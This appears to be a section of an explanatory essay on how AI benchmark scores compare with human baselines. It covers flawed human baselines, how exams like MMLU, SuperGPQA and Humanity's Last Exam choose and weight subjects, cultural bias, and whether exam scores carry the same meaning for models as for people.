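Declerck and colleagues found a different problem in SQuAD1.1, a reading test in which people mark the words in a passage that answer a question. Its makers set the human baseline by comparing one worker's answers with those of other workers. If two people chose slightly different but equally sensible phrases, the difference could count as a mistake, so the baseline probably understates how well people read.

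Workers' pay varied widely. They earned an average of $3.60 an hour on the reading task ReCoRD and $23.75 on six other SuperGLUE tasks. SQuAD1.1 paid $9 an hour, and its instructions suggested finishing five questions in two minutes. Badly paid, hurried workers may not read carefully. Declerck and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the systems outscored people by so much on ReCoRD, but they did not show that higher pay would have closed the gap.

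Of these flaws, low pay and haste probably lower the human score, while voting raises it. Adding a few points therefore can't correct the old baselines, and researchers would have to test people again.

Reporting has remained patchy since then, at least for tests that combine pictures and text. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports on 101 such benchmarks and found that 49 gave a human baseline. Only one of the 49 mentioned a time limit. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether people spent ten seconds or ten minutes on each question.

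### Better baselines

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how developers describe these comparisons when they test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and elsewhere. They cite work on human baselines by Wei and colleagues (2025), which criticizes developers for describing models as "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were.

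Under STREAM, a developer that uses a human baseline should report who the people were, how it recruited them, what they scored, how their test differed from the model's, and how it elicited their performance. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one was not appropriate or feasible and offer another comparison.

Under these rules, anyone reporting GPT-4's 90th percentile would have had to say that most of the comparison group had already failed the exam, which would have given readers an obvious reason to doubt the result. OpenAI would have had to give more information about its PhD holders than their degrees. Anyone quoting MMLU's 89.8% would have had to say that there was no group of people to describe.

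McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM covers how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer who asked three tired students to answer virology questions, and said so clearly, could meet the reporting rules for a baseline. Readers would at least be able to see that the comparison was weak.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the new standard with reports that three leading developers published in spring 2025. All three included several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. Each developer reported details that others left out, so they could improve a good deal just by copying one another.

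Even with clear reporting, evaluators still have to choose the right people for the comparison. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) gives experts questions matched to their own specialty. This avoids the common practice of averaging in questions from outside their field, which makes experts look worse than they are. In the earlier example with five subjects, matching would raise the specialists' baseline from 45 to 85, so a model that scored 60 would go from 15 points above the baseline to 25 points below it.

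Testers still have to judge how closely to match people to questions. A virologist who studies influenza may know little about plant viruses, and someone who has spent years on one influenza protein will know things about it that other influenza researchers don't. Closer matching makes the standard harder to beat but leaves fewer people to set it. For someone deciding whether to ask a model or a specialist, it makes sense to compare the model with the kind of specialist people normally consult.

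### The missing baseline for Humanity's Last Exam

The claim that human experts outscore models on Humanity's Last Exam by 40 points or more does not seem to be based on any measurement. Phan and colleagues relied on experts to write and review the questions, but the exam's official page gives scores only for models. IntuitionLabs, a company that publishes a guide to the exam, also says the study did not directly measure an overall human score.

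The claim is also hard to interpret because the models keep improving. When o1 scored 8.0% in early 2025, experts would have needed 48% to be 40 points ahead. By autumn 2026, the top model on the official ranking had 54.8%, so experts would need about 95%, which no single person could approach.

A panel of specialists might score highly if each answered only questions in their own field. The question writers would presumably score close to 100%, only because the answer key consists of their own answers. Other specialists might do much worse, since prizes of up to $5,000 for questions that stumped the models gave writers a reason to ask about obscure points that even close colleagues may not know.

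The missing baseline also makes high scores hard to interpret. The exam's makers say high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions, but without experts' scores, nobody knows what accuracy counts as expert-level. IntuitionLabs suggests that a model scoring above 50% would be approaching that level. The leading model now does, but the 50% threshold does not come from testing experts.

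It is also unclear whose expertise the exam represents. *A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* raises the concern that the process of creating the exam favoured the perspectives of English-speaking, Western academic institutions. In practice, the "frontier of human knowledge" described in the exam's publicity consists of what its contributors knew and chose to ask about.

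Researchers could get a useful baseline from a random sample of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They could give each sampled question to several specialists who did not write it, with enough time and pay to take it seriously. Recruitment would be the main difficulty. GPQA needed experts in three sciences, but even a modest sample from Humanity's Last Exam would need people who can read Palmyrene and people who know hummingbird anatomy.

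## Which subjects should be tested, and how much should each count?

Nobody has a complete list of what people know, so anyone who writes a general exam has to decide which subjects to include and how much each one counts. These decisions can raise or lower a model's score and change which of two models scores higher.

### Where a list of subjects could come from

Universities already divide knowledge into subjects, so their departments are an obvious place to start. *SuperGPQA* (Du, Yao and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach unusually far, with 26,529 multiple-choice questions in 285 graduate-level subfields and at least 50 questions in each. Du and colleagues thought exams like MMLU and GPQA concentrated too much on popular subjects such as mathematics, physics and law, so they added fields such as aquaculture, wood science and tourism management. But a list of graduate subjects still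 leaves out most trades, such as carpentry and bricklaying.

Universities also differ in what they teach. SuperGPQA has 268 questions on traditional Chinese medicine, 205 on military science and 87 on psychology. Many of its questions are translated from Chinese textbooks, and a team using American or Nigerian textbooks would probably have ended up with a different mix of subjects.

Libraries have to find a place for every book they own, so their classifications cover cookery, sport and home repair as well as academic subjects. These classifications also reflect the people who made them. The Dewey Decimal system, which an American librarian devised in 1876, traditionally has ten divisions for religion, of which seven cover the Bible and Christianity and one covers all other religions.

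A list of subjects based on library classifications leaves out knowledge that nobody has recorded. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that only half of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have a written form. Much of what people pass on by word of mouth in the other half, such as stories, family histories and farming methods, is missing from libraries.

UNESCO's classification of fields of education includes vocational courses, so it lists hairdressing and the building trades as well as physics. It leaves out what people learn without taking a course.

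An examiner could also start from occupations, as OpenAI does in GDPval, its test of work tasks. O\*NET, a database run by the US Department of Labor, describes more than 900 occupations, from judges to roofers, and rates how much each one relies on 33 areas of knowledge. It includes the trades that university lists omit. To set weights, the examiner could count each occupation by the number of people in it. But O\*NET describes American jobs, and people know a great deal that nobody pays them for, such as the history of their village or the rules of their religion.

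Psychologists have tried to find out what people know. Phillip Ackerman called specialised knowledge the "dark matter" of adult intelligence, because it matters a great deal and is hard to measure. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, a paper on how psychologists construct tests, quotes the view that there are "probably as many domains of knowledge as there are occupations", plus others for pursuits outside work.

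Researchers such as Diana Steger, Ulrich Schroeders and Oliver Wilhelm map these domains by giving people questions on many topics and applying factor analysis to the results. According to *Measuring planetary health knowledge*, work of this kind has found four broad areas: humanities, social sciences, natural sciences and life sciences. These areas contain 34 narrower domains, such as architecture and geography.

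The statistics can only group questions that someone has already written, so the subjects still depend on what the writers chose to ask, and the writers have mostly started from school. One widely used German test takes about 20 minutes and has 64 questions, four in each of 16 domains taken from the national curriculum. A sample question in *Knowledge Is Power for Medical Assistants* asks whether Friedrich Nietzsche was a historian, a philosopher, a mathematician or a chemist. That study separately measured what medical assistants knew about their own job.

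In *Measuring Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Rusche and Ziegler (2023) tried to avoid relying on the curriculum by writing new questions on a broader range of topics, which they gave to 1,450 people. They wrote the test for Germans and warn that such tests cannot simply be translated for use elsewhere. Psychologists' usual definition of this kind of ability, quoted in *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice*, is similarly limited to the language, information and concepts "of a specific culture".

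### How free questions shaped MMLU

*The predictors of general knowledge*, a study of Spanish speakers, points out that a test would need a huge number of questions to measure everything one person knows. Models don't get tired, so an exam for them can be hundreds of times longer than one for people. The harder problem is finding enough good questions.

The students who compiled MMLU used free online questions, which affected the subjects they could cover. Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the 57 subjects into humanities, social sciences, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and "Other". The "Other" group contains subjects that fitted nowhere else or "for which there are not thousands of freely available questions". It includes professional medicine, accounting and nutrition. Agriculture, which employs about a quarter of the world's workers, is covered in a subject called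 "Miscellaneous", along with pop culture.

The supply of questions also affected how much each subject counts. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists the number of questions per subject in the 14,042-question version that researchers use for scoring. A few of them show the range:

| Subject | Questions | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 | 10.9% |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 6.4% |
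| Miscellaneous | 783 | 5.6% |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 1.9% |
| Sociology | 201 | 1.4% |
| College chemistry | 100 | 0.7% |

Ten subjects have 100 questions each, and professional law has more than all ten combined. It has almost exactly as many questions as the fifteen smallest subjects combined, which include college mathematics, college physics and medical genetics. If every question counts equally, a model that improves from 50% to 90% in professional law gains 4.4 points overall, while the same improvement in college chemistry adds 0.3 points.

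Giving law this much weight is hard to justify, since fewer than 1% of American workers are lawyers. But law questions were easy to get, because would-be lawyers practise on large numbers of multiple-choice questions, many of them free. The moral scenarios were also easy to get, since Hendrycks and several co-authors had published them in another dataset the same year.

Tests based on MMLU can inherit its subject weights. *LAG-MMLU* (2025) uses MMLU questions to test models in Latvian and in Giriama, a language of coastal Kenya. It has 57 questions on professional law and one on anatomy.

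A simple remedy is to score each subject separately and then average those scores. *An Improved Traditional Chinese Evaluation Suite for Foundation Model* (2024) averages the subject scores within each of four categories, then averages the four results. The humanities therefore count for a quarter of the overall score, though they have only 9% of the test's questions.

Equal weights are still a choice, because a field counts for more when someone divides it into more subjects. MMLU has separate subjects for elementary, high school and college mathematics, and another for abstract algebra, but only one for sociology. If all 57 subjects count equally, mathematics counts at least four times as much as sociology.

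### Hard questions with short answers

Experts wrote new questions for Humanity's Last Exam, so it did not depend on what was free online, but its mix of subjects is even less balanced. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, chemistry 7% and engineering 4%. The humanities and social sciences, which include history, law, economics and literature, together make up 9%, or about 225 questions. The remaining 9% falls under "Other".

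The makers acknowledge that the exam leans towards mathematics and science. This was partly deliberate, because they wanted difficult mathematics problems to test reasoning that is useful in many fields. Such problems are a sensible way to test reasoning, but that doesn't justify giving mathematics two-fifths of a test of knowledge.

The exam's filter also affects which questions appear within each subject. The organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time had failed, and models fail less often on what a field's practitioners use every day, because so many people have written about it. Suppose a field has 900 facts that specialists use routinely and 100 obscure ones, with one question about each. If a model answers 95% of the routine questions and 40% of the obscure ones correctly, an exam that keeps only the questions it gets wrong will contain 45 routine questions and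 60 obscure ones. Obscure facts would then make up 57% of the exam, although they are only a tenth of the field.

These numbers are invented, but the guidelines for contributors did allow questions on very specific topics, including historical details and "trivia and local customs". *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives some idea of how common such questions are in physics. The researchers wanted problems that take several steps of physical reasoning, and they kept 99 of the 144 text-only questions that required an exact answer. The questions they removed included some that only tested recall, such as the exponents of certain terms in little-known theories.

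The filter can also change the balance between subjects. If the models of 2024 were weaker in mathematics than in history, more mathematics questions would have passed the filter, and that weakness would have given mathematics a larger share of the exam.

The need for automatic scoring also favors subjects like physics, where the answer is often a number, over subjects like history, where it is often an argument. Short-answer questions can test whether a model knows when two countries signed a treaty, but can't easily test whether it understands why the treaty failed. Humanity's Last Exam excludes open-ended questions and matters of interpretation, although historians and literary scholars spend much of their time on both.

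*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) strictly filtered MMLU-Pro for questions that still make sense without their answer options. This reduced about 12,000 questions to 5,500 and shifted the mix towards engineering, mathematics, physics and chemistry, where answers are often numbers. The researchers then had to sample evenly across subjects to restore the balance.

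SuperGPQA has a similar tilt even though Du and colleagues gathered about the same number of reference books for each subfield. More of the science questions met their standards for quality and difficulty, so science, engineering and medicine make up 77% of the exam. Of the 7,050 questions they labelled hard, 95% are in science and engineering, while three are in history and one is in sociology.

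This does not show that sociology is easy, because annotators judged difficulty partly by how often models answered correctly, and hard problems in sociology rarely fit into a multiple-choice question. Du and colleagues defend the tilt as a natural result of testing complex reasoning. Humanity's Last Exam gives much the same defence.

### How weights change a score

Suppose a model scores 80 in mathematics and 50 in each of the other seven groups in Humanity's Last Exam. With mathematics at 41%, its overall score is

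0.41 × 80 + 0.59 × 50 = 62.3

If all eight groups count equally, the score falls to

(80 + 7 × 50) / 8 = 53.75

The model's knowledge is the same in both cases. The 8.55-point difference comes from multiplying the change in the weight of mathematics (41% minus 12.5%) by the 30-point gap between the model's scores. Weights therefore matter more for a model with uneven scores. A second model that scored 60 in every group would total 60 under any weights. It would lose to the first model on the exam's own weights and beat it easily on equal weights. The first model scores higher only if mathematics counts for more than a third of the total.

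This has happened with real models. Du and colleagues averaged each model's SuperGPQA results in four ways. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, and o3-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason step by step, which they ran at its "high" setting.

| What counts equally | o3-mini (high) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Every question | 55.2% | 48.2% |
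| Each of 285 subfields | 54.9% | 51.4% |
| Each of 72 fields | 52.1% | 51.2% |
| Each of 13 disciplines | 48.3% | 53.2% |

OpenAI's model leads Claude by seven points when every question counts equally, but trails by almost five when every discipline counts equally. It scored 61.7% in science, compared with Claude's 45.0%, and 36.8% in history, compared with Claude's 53.6%. The large number of science questions helps it less when questions are grouped into broader categories that each count equally.

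Equal weighting makes the overall score less precise, because it gives more influence to disciplines with few questions. One sociology question then has as much effect as 69 science questions, and a sociology score based on 143 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. However, errors in different disciplines partly cancel out. If we treat the questions as independent, the margin for the overall score grows only from about 0.6 points to 1.2, which is far too little to explain the change in ranking.

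No set of weights is right for every purpose. A hospital choosing a model should give medicine a lot of weight, whatever its share of human knowledge.

### American and Western knowledge

Because MMLU's compilers used English-language sources, many of its questions are about the United States. To measure how many, Singh and colleagues took 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had at least three people review each one. They counted a question as culturally sensitive if at least half of its reviewers said answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

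By this standard, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive, including 68% of those in the humanities but only about 3% in STEM. Of the culturally sensitive questions that required regional knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Of those that required cultural knowledge, 86.5% were about Western culture and 1.1% about African cultures.

The figure is probably higher than 28% for the test as people normally score it, because Singh and colleagues took the same number of questions from each subject. Moral scenarios makes up over 6% of the test but was under 2% of their sample. Every question they sampled from it was culturally sensitive, partly because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US.

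However, the label is broad. More than 80% of the philosophy questions were labeled culturally sensitive, presumably because so many are about European and American philosophers. A question about Kant requires knowledge of Western culture, but it isn't parochial in the way a question about American accounting rules is. The problem is that so few questions are about philosophers from elsewhere.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in 42 languages, using the whole sample and each of its two parts separately. Leaving out the culturally sensitive questions changed the rank of 3.4 models on average, usually by one place, while using only those questions changed the rank of 5.7.

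This difference is weaker evidence of cultural bias than it seems. The culturally sensitive part is less than half the size of the other part, so chance affects it more and it has less influence on the overall ranking. It also consists mostly of humanities questions, with very few from STEM, so a model could move up because it is good at history in general, not because it knows more about the West. Still, the results show that removing these questions would not change MMLU's ranking of models much.

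SuperGPQA may favour Chinese models in a similar way. Du and colleagues suggest that Chinese companies' models did well partly because so many questions came from Chinese textbooks. But when disciplines count equally, the lead of ByteDance's Doubao over Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrinks from 6.9 points to 1.2. Much of that lead may therefore have come from the large number of science and engineering questions.

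Translating an exam doesn't change its subject matter, so researchers have built tests from local material for Arabic, Chinese, Indonesian, Korean and other languages. One of the largest, INCLUDE, draws on local exams in 44 languages.

*Alvorada-Bench* (2025) uses Brazilian university entrance exams. The models it tested averaged 93.9% in human sciences and 62.7% in mathematics, so they had more difficulty with mathematics than with the local humanities syllabus. The best reasoning models had largely closed the gap, with OpenAI's o3 scoring 93.8% in mathematics. But Brazil is a favourable case for models because it is a large country and there is a lot of Portuguese text to train on. Singh and colleagues found lower and more variable scores in languages with less text online, such as Yoruba and Sinhala.

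### When the choice of subjects matters less

The choice and weighting of subjects would matter less if a model that is good at one subject were usually good at the others. This is roughly true of people on the German general-knowledge test. *Environment-Specific vs. General Knowledge and Their Role in Pro-environmental Behavior* reports that test scores show a strong general factor and little that is specific to each domain. People who know more chemistry also tend to know more about music, so replacing one subject with another would not change their ranking much. However, the test covers school subjects. A nurse and a plumber would differ far more in their knowledge of nursing and plumbing.

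Models' scores in different subjects also tend to rise and fall together, so some results change little when subjects are weighted differently. The same three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1, take the top three places on SuperGPQA under all four ways of averaging. On MMLU, GPT-3 scores 43.9% if every question counts equally and 44.2% if the four categories do, so the large excess of law questions made little difference.

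Correlations are less useful when models have similar scores or are unusually specialised. DeepSeek-R1 beats DeepSeek-R1-Zero by 1.6 points when questions count equally, but loses by one point when disciplines count equally. o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also swapped places despite the correlation across many models.

Correlations between subjects are even less useful for judging whether a model has reached a human standard. Suppose three models score 80, 70 and 60 in mathematics and 50, 40 and 30 in history. Their scores are perfectly correlated, so they would rank in the same order however the two subjects were weighted. But the best model's average could be anything from 50 to 80, depending on how much mathematics counts. If specialists score 75 in their own subjects, that model is better than the mathematicians and far behind the historians. An examiner who tested only mathematics would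 rank the three models correctly but wrongly conclude that the best one matched specialists in history.

Researchers can also calculate correlations only for subjects that someone has tested. Physics, law and history all have textbooks, which a model may have been trained on. Good results in all three would be little evidence of whether it knows how a village in coastal Kenya settles land disputes, if nobody has written the customs down.

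## Does an exam score mean the same for a model as for a person?

When a medical board licenses a doctor who has passed an exam, it assumes that someone who can answer the questions will also treat patients competently. The exam tests only part of what a doctor needs, and the board infers the rest from what it knows about people. Those assumptions may not hold for a model that gets the same score.

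### From answers to a decision

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, described the use of a test as a chain of inferences, each needing its own evidence. Examiners first turn answers into a score, which requires a correct key and fair marking. They then treat the score as an estimate of how the candidate would do on all similar questions. They infer from that estimate how well the candidate would do in practice, and finally make a decision, such as granting a licence.

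If a candidate gets 80 out of 100 medical questions right, and the questions are a random sample from a large bank, the candidate would probably get between 72% and 88% of the whole bank right. Asking more questions narrows that range, but it cannot show how the candidate treats patients. That requires evidence from outside the exam. Whether a score is high enough also depends on how much harm mistakes could do, so a score that is good enough for a study aid may be too low for a doctor working alone.

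In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) draw on Kane's work and say that their scores reflect a model's observed performance, not its underlying competence. "PhD-level" is a claim about competence, so a company that bases it on GPQA scores is making at least one further inference.

### Construct validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its results are decent evidence that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra. They are much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because that claim goes much further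 beyond what was measured.

In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed using a network of predictions to check claims about what a test measures. If an exam measures knowledge of chemistry, for example, scores should rise after a chemistry course, be higher among people who do well in the laboratory, and depend little on typing speed. Each prediction that could have failed but didn't makes the claim more credible.

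Kearns explains why the correlations that should be weak matter as much as those that should be strong. Scores on one mathematics benchmark should correlate strongly with scores on another (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on history trivia (discriminant validity). If a mathematics benchmark correlated equally well with everything, it would be hard to say that it measured anything mathematical.

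Samuel Messick, another influential theorist of testing, also wanted examiners to consider the consequences of using a test. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that a heavy emphasis on olympiad problems might lead AI developers to neglect other kinds of reasoning.

### How well exams work for people

Intelligence tests are the best-studied human tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research showing that general intelligence, as these tests measure it, strongly predicts people's job performance, education and health. Licensing exams are harder to check because people who fail don't get to practise, so nobody finds out how their patients or clients would have fared.

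Even a very good exam can be a modest guide to practice. Suppose exam scores have a correlation of 0.9 with knowledge of a subject, and knowledge has a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of people's work. If the exam is related to work only through knowledge, the correlation between scores and work is

0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. With these invented figures, exam scores would account for about 20% of the differences in how well people work.

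The bar exam has specific gaps. The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* notes that the Uniform Bar Exam is not based on any particular jurisdiction's laws. It also quotes Eric Martínez, who considers essay writing, GPT-4's weak point, closer to lawyers' daily work than the rest of the exam.

Licensing boards can accept these gaps because they have other evidence. A new doctor has normally spent years in medical school and on hospital wards, where supervisors would probably have noticed someone who knew the textbook but could not talk to a patient.

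Boards can also take many of a candidate's abilities for granted. No medical exam tests whether a candidate can recognise the same patient the next morning. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that developers of human tests try out questions on a sample of people before using them. They look at each question's difficulty (how many people get it right) and its discrimination (how well it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones). A question that everyone gets right doesn't separate candidates, so there is little point in keeping it. The finished exam therefore leaves out what candidates have in common.

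People also tend to learn a subject in a predictable order. Someone who can diagnose a rare blood disorder almost certainly knows what red blood cells do, so an examiner can infer from a right answer to a hard question that the person could probably answer many easier ones. A model doesn't have to learn in that order. It may have trained on dozens of articles about the rare disorder and very little about something that every nurse knows but people rarely write down.

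### The same question in two groups

Test specialists have a formal way to say that a test works alike for two groups. They call it measurement invariance, and the standard definition comes from William Meredith's work in 1993. Let *X* be the answers to a test, *θ* the ability that the test is meant to measure, and *g* the group a test-taker belongs to. The test is invariant if

*F*(*X* | *θ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *θ*)

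where *F* is the probability distribution of the answers. In other words, once we know how able a test-taker is, learning whether it is a person or a model should not change our expectations about its answers.

Item response theory, a set of statistical models that test developers use, applies this idea to single questions. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a right answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

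Here *b* is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of getting it right. The discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. A three-parameter version, which Kearns adapts for AI benchmarks, also allows for lucky guesses.

Suppose a question asks for the year in which two countries signed an obscure treaty. Its discrimination, *a*, is 1.5 for everyone, but its difficulty, *b*, is 2 for people and −1 for models, which have trained on encyclopedias. If a person and a model both have an ability of 1, the person's chance of answering correctly is 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)), or 18%, and the model's is 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or 95%.

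Now suppose that a question about a simple drawing has the opposite difficulties, −1 for people and 2 for models.

| Questions in the exam | Person's expected score | Model's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Only ones like the treaty | 18% | 95% |
| Only ones like the drawing | 95% | 18% |
| Half of each | 57% | 57% |

On a balanced exam, the model and the person get equal scores, matching their equal ability. But an exam writer who wanted to rank people would probably drop the drawing questions, because nearly all good candidates would get them right. The model would then appear to know far more than the person.

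Saying that a model and a person have "equal ability" assumes that both can be placed on the same scale. That scale has no natural zero, so researchers can place two groups on it only if they have some questions that they know work the same way for both. There is no agreed set of such questions for people and models. Without one, when a model does better on the treaty questions, researchers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from a real difference in knowledge.

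### The case against human tests

In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests...*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving a model an intelligence test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

One argument that exam scores mean something different for a model starts with how developers build human tests. They write questions to measure a trait, try them on a defined group of people, and fit a statistical model that links the answers to the trait. The scores have a known meaning only for that group, which is why the SAT, an American college admission test, isn't suitable for assessing young children. Language models were not part of the group, and the trait itself may not apply to them, since psychologists developed concepts such as personality by studying creatures with bodies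 and social lives.

Sühr and colleagues tested this on a personality questionnaire. One item, meant to reflect open-mindedness, asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness, which measures how closely answers to the item track the trait, was 0.60. Open-mindedness therefore accounted for 36% of the variation in people's answers. When the researchers ran GPT-4 through the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, which is about 6% of the variation. They concluded that the item could not be used to measure a model's personality.

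An average score similar to people's is weak evidence that a model answers a questionnaire as people do. People's averages on these questionnaires tend to be near the middle of the scale. A model that chose the same option every time could also end up there, because the scoring reverses some of the items.

This is good evidence about personality tests, but the same case is harder to make against knowledge exams. Unlike the questionnaire items, a chemistry question has a right answer, and a model that gives it has done something useful regardless of how it produced the answer. Sühr and colleagues also accept that treating 100 runs of one model as if they were 100 people is open to dispute.

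Much of Kane's chain holds even if models and people are completely different. A model that correctly answers 90% of a random sample from a bank of chemistry questions will get about 90% of the rest right, whether or not it resembles a chemist. The objection applies when someone concludes that the model must be a competent chemist because a person with the same score would be. That conclusion assumes that the link between exam scores and practice in people also holds for models, which nobody has shown.

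Soon after OpenAI announced GPT-4's exam results, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more practical version of the argument in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They argue that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work. A model trained on many exam questions can therefore do well on new ones with shallower reasoning than a person would need, but that reasoning may fail when a client asks about the legal effects of a new technology or a recent judgment.

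Narayanan and Kapoor argue that professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills, which are harder to test in a standard way. This bias matters more for models because they are best at subject knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer studies of how well models do professional tasks, and of professionals using models at work.

Their description of models as shallow reasoners dates from 2023 and is the part of the argument most likely to be outdated for newer models. The point about evidence doesn't depend on that description, because a bar exam score could be poor evidence of a model's legal ability even if the model were an excellent lawyer.

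A program can score well on an intelligence test without having the general ability the test is meant to measure. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes how developers can study the kinds of problems in a human intelligence test, work out how to solve them, and write that solution into a program. Thomas Evans did much the same in the 1960s with a program called ANALOGY. A person who solves such problems is probably good at other kinds of reasoning, but in these programs the developer did much of the reasoning. Language models are far more general than ANALOGY, and their results on many different tests provide some evidence of how general they are.

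### Do correlations between tests answer the objection?

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, which is evidence that their scores reflect more than tricks that work on only one exam.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests, many of them from MMLU. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, whereas the average among people taking varied mental tests is usually between 0.45 and 0.50. A general factor, a single underlying quantity that statisticians infer from such correlations, accounted for 66% of the variation in models' scores, versus the usual 40 to 50% for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a stronger factor, at 75%, among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

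The figures are high partly because tests for models can have thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of chance on the scores. The 12 tests were also fairly similar, and none measured spatial ability. However, their average correlation was still higher than the 0.55 to 0.60 typical of verbal tests for people.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each model a single capability number. It uses the two-parameter formula above, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions, fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

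The capability number also predicts performance outside ordinary exams. Other researchers had estimated each model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. The capability numbers accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this length, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond alone. According to the fitted formula, the difference of 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to tasks about 48 times as long. This is the kind of prediction that Cronbach and Meehl wanted, and it counts against the view that exam scores measure only how well a model does on exams.

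However, a single number cannot fully describe a model, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on images. Ho and colleagues chose a single number because it was the simplest approach and they wanted to see whether it would be useful.

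As in the earlier example of mathematics and history scores, correlations between models don't show how models compare with people. In the treaty example, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 have an 82%, 95% and 99% chance of answering the treaty question correctly, and a 5%, 18% and 50% chance on the drawing question. A researcher with data only from models would see a strong general ability. Yet the treaty question is easier than the drawing question for models and harder for people.

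A test can rank models reliably without measuring their exact level, as work on image recognition shows. When researchers rebuilt two well-known sets of test pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues cite this result to defend using benchmarks to compare models, but add that such rankings are stable only when the models have trained on the same data. A comparison with people can never meet that condition.

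### What the general factor measures

Models could have a strong general factor for reasons unrelated to any general ability. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age. Similarly, Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything. Developers also train their models on overlapping text and try to raise their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. The correlation between capability numbers and time horizons may also be inflated because newer models do better on both.

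Krakauer therefore separates a statistical general factor, which only summarises correlations, from a causal one, a real capacity that produces them. Correlations alone establish only the statistical factor, and they can change. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from the period when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend, but the fall suggests that a strong general factor is not a permanent feature of language models.

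Another possible explanation is a model's size, the number of adjustable values in its network. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and the general factor. They leave open whether the factor reflects something like intelligence or only achievement, meaning the skill and knowledge a model acquired in training.

The researchers also expected to find some of the broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, such as reasoning and knowledge of mathematics. They sorted the 12 tests into four such groups, but this grouping did not produce a sensible result. Instead, they found the general factor and one smaller factor that combined reading with subject knowledge. This weakens the case for treating model scores like human ones. But no people took the tests, and the researchers assigned tests to abilities by their content, so the grouping could have failed because of how they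 sorted the tests rather than because of the models.

Kearns tested the size explanation on a larger sample, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on topics such as logic, dates and sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and model size accounted for about 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size could influence several abilities and scores could rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In this analysis no single factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

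The results don't fully support Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve but left size out, the split was 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before, so the general factor broke up mainly because of the curve. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as among human mental tests.

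The new model was also slightly better than an existing method at predicting scores on tasks it had not seen, with an average error of 1.156 against 1.473. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The tasks were mostly reasoning puzzles, so the results may not apply to exams in medicine or history.

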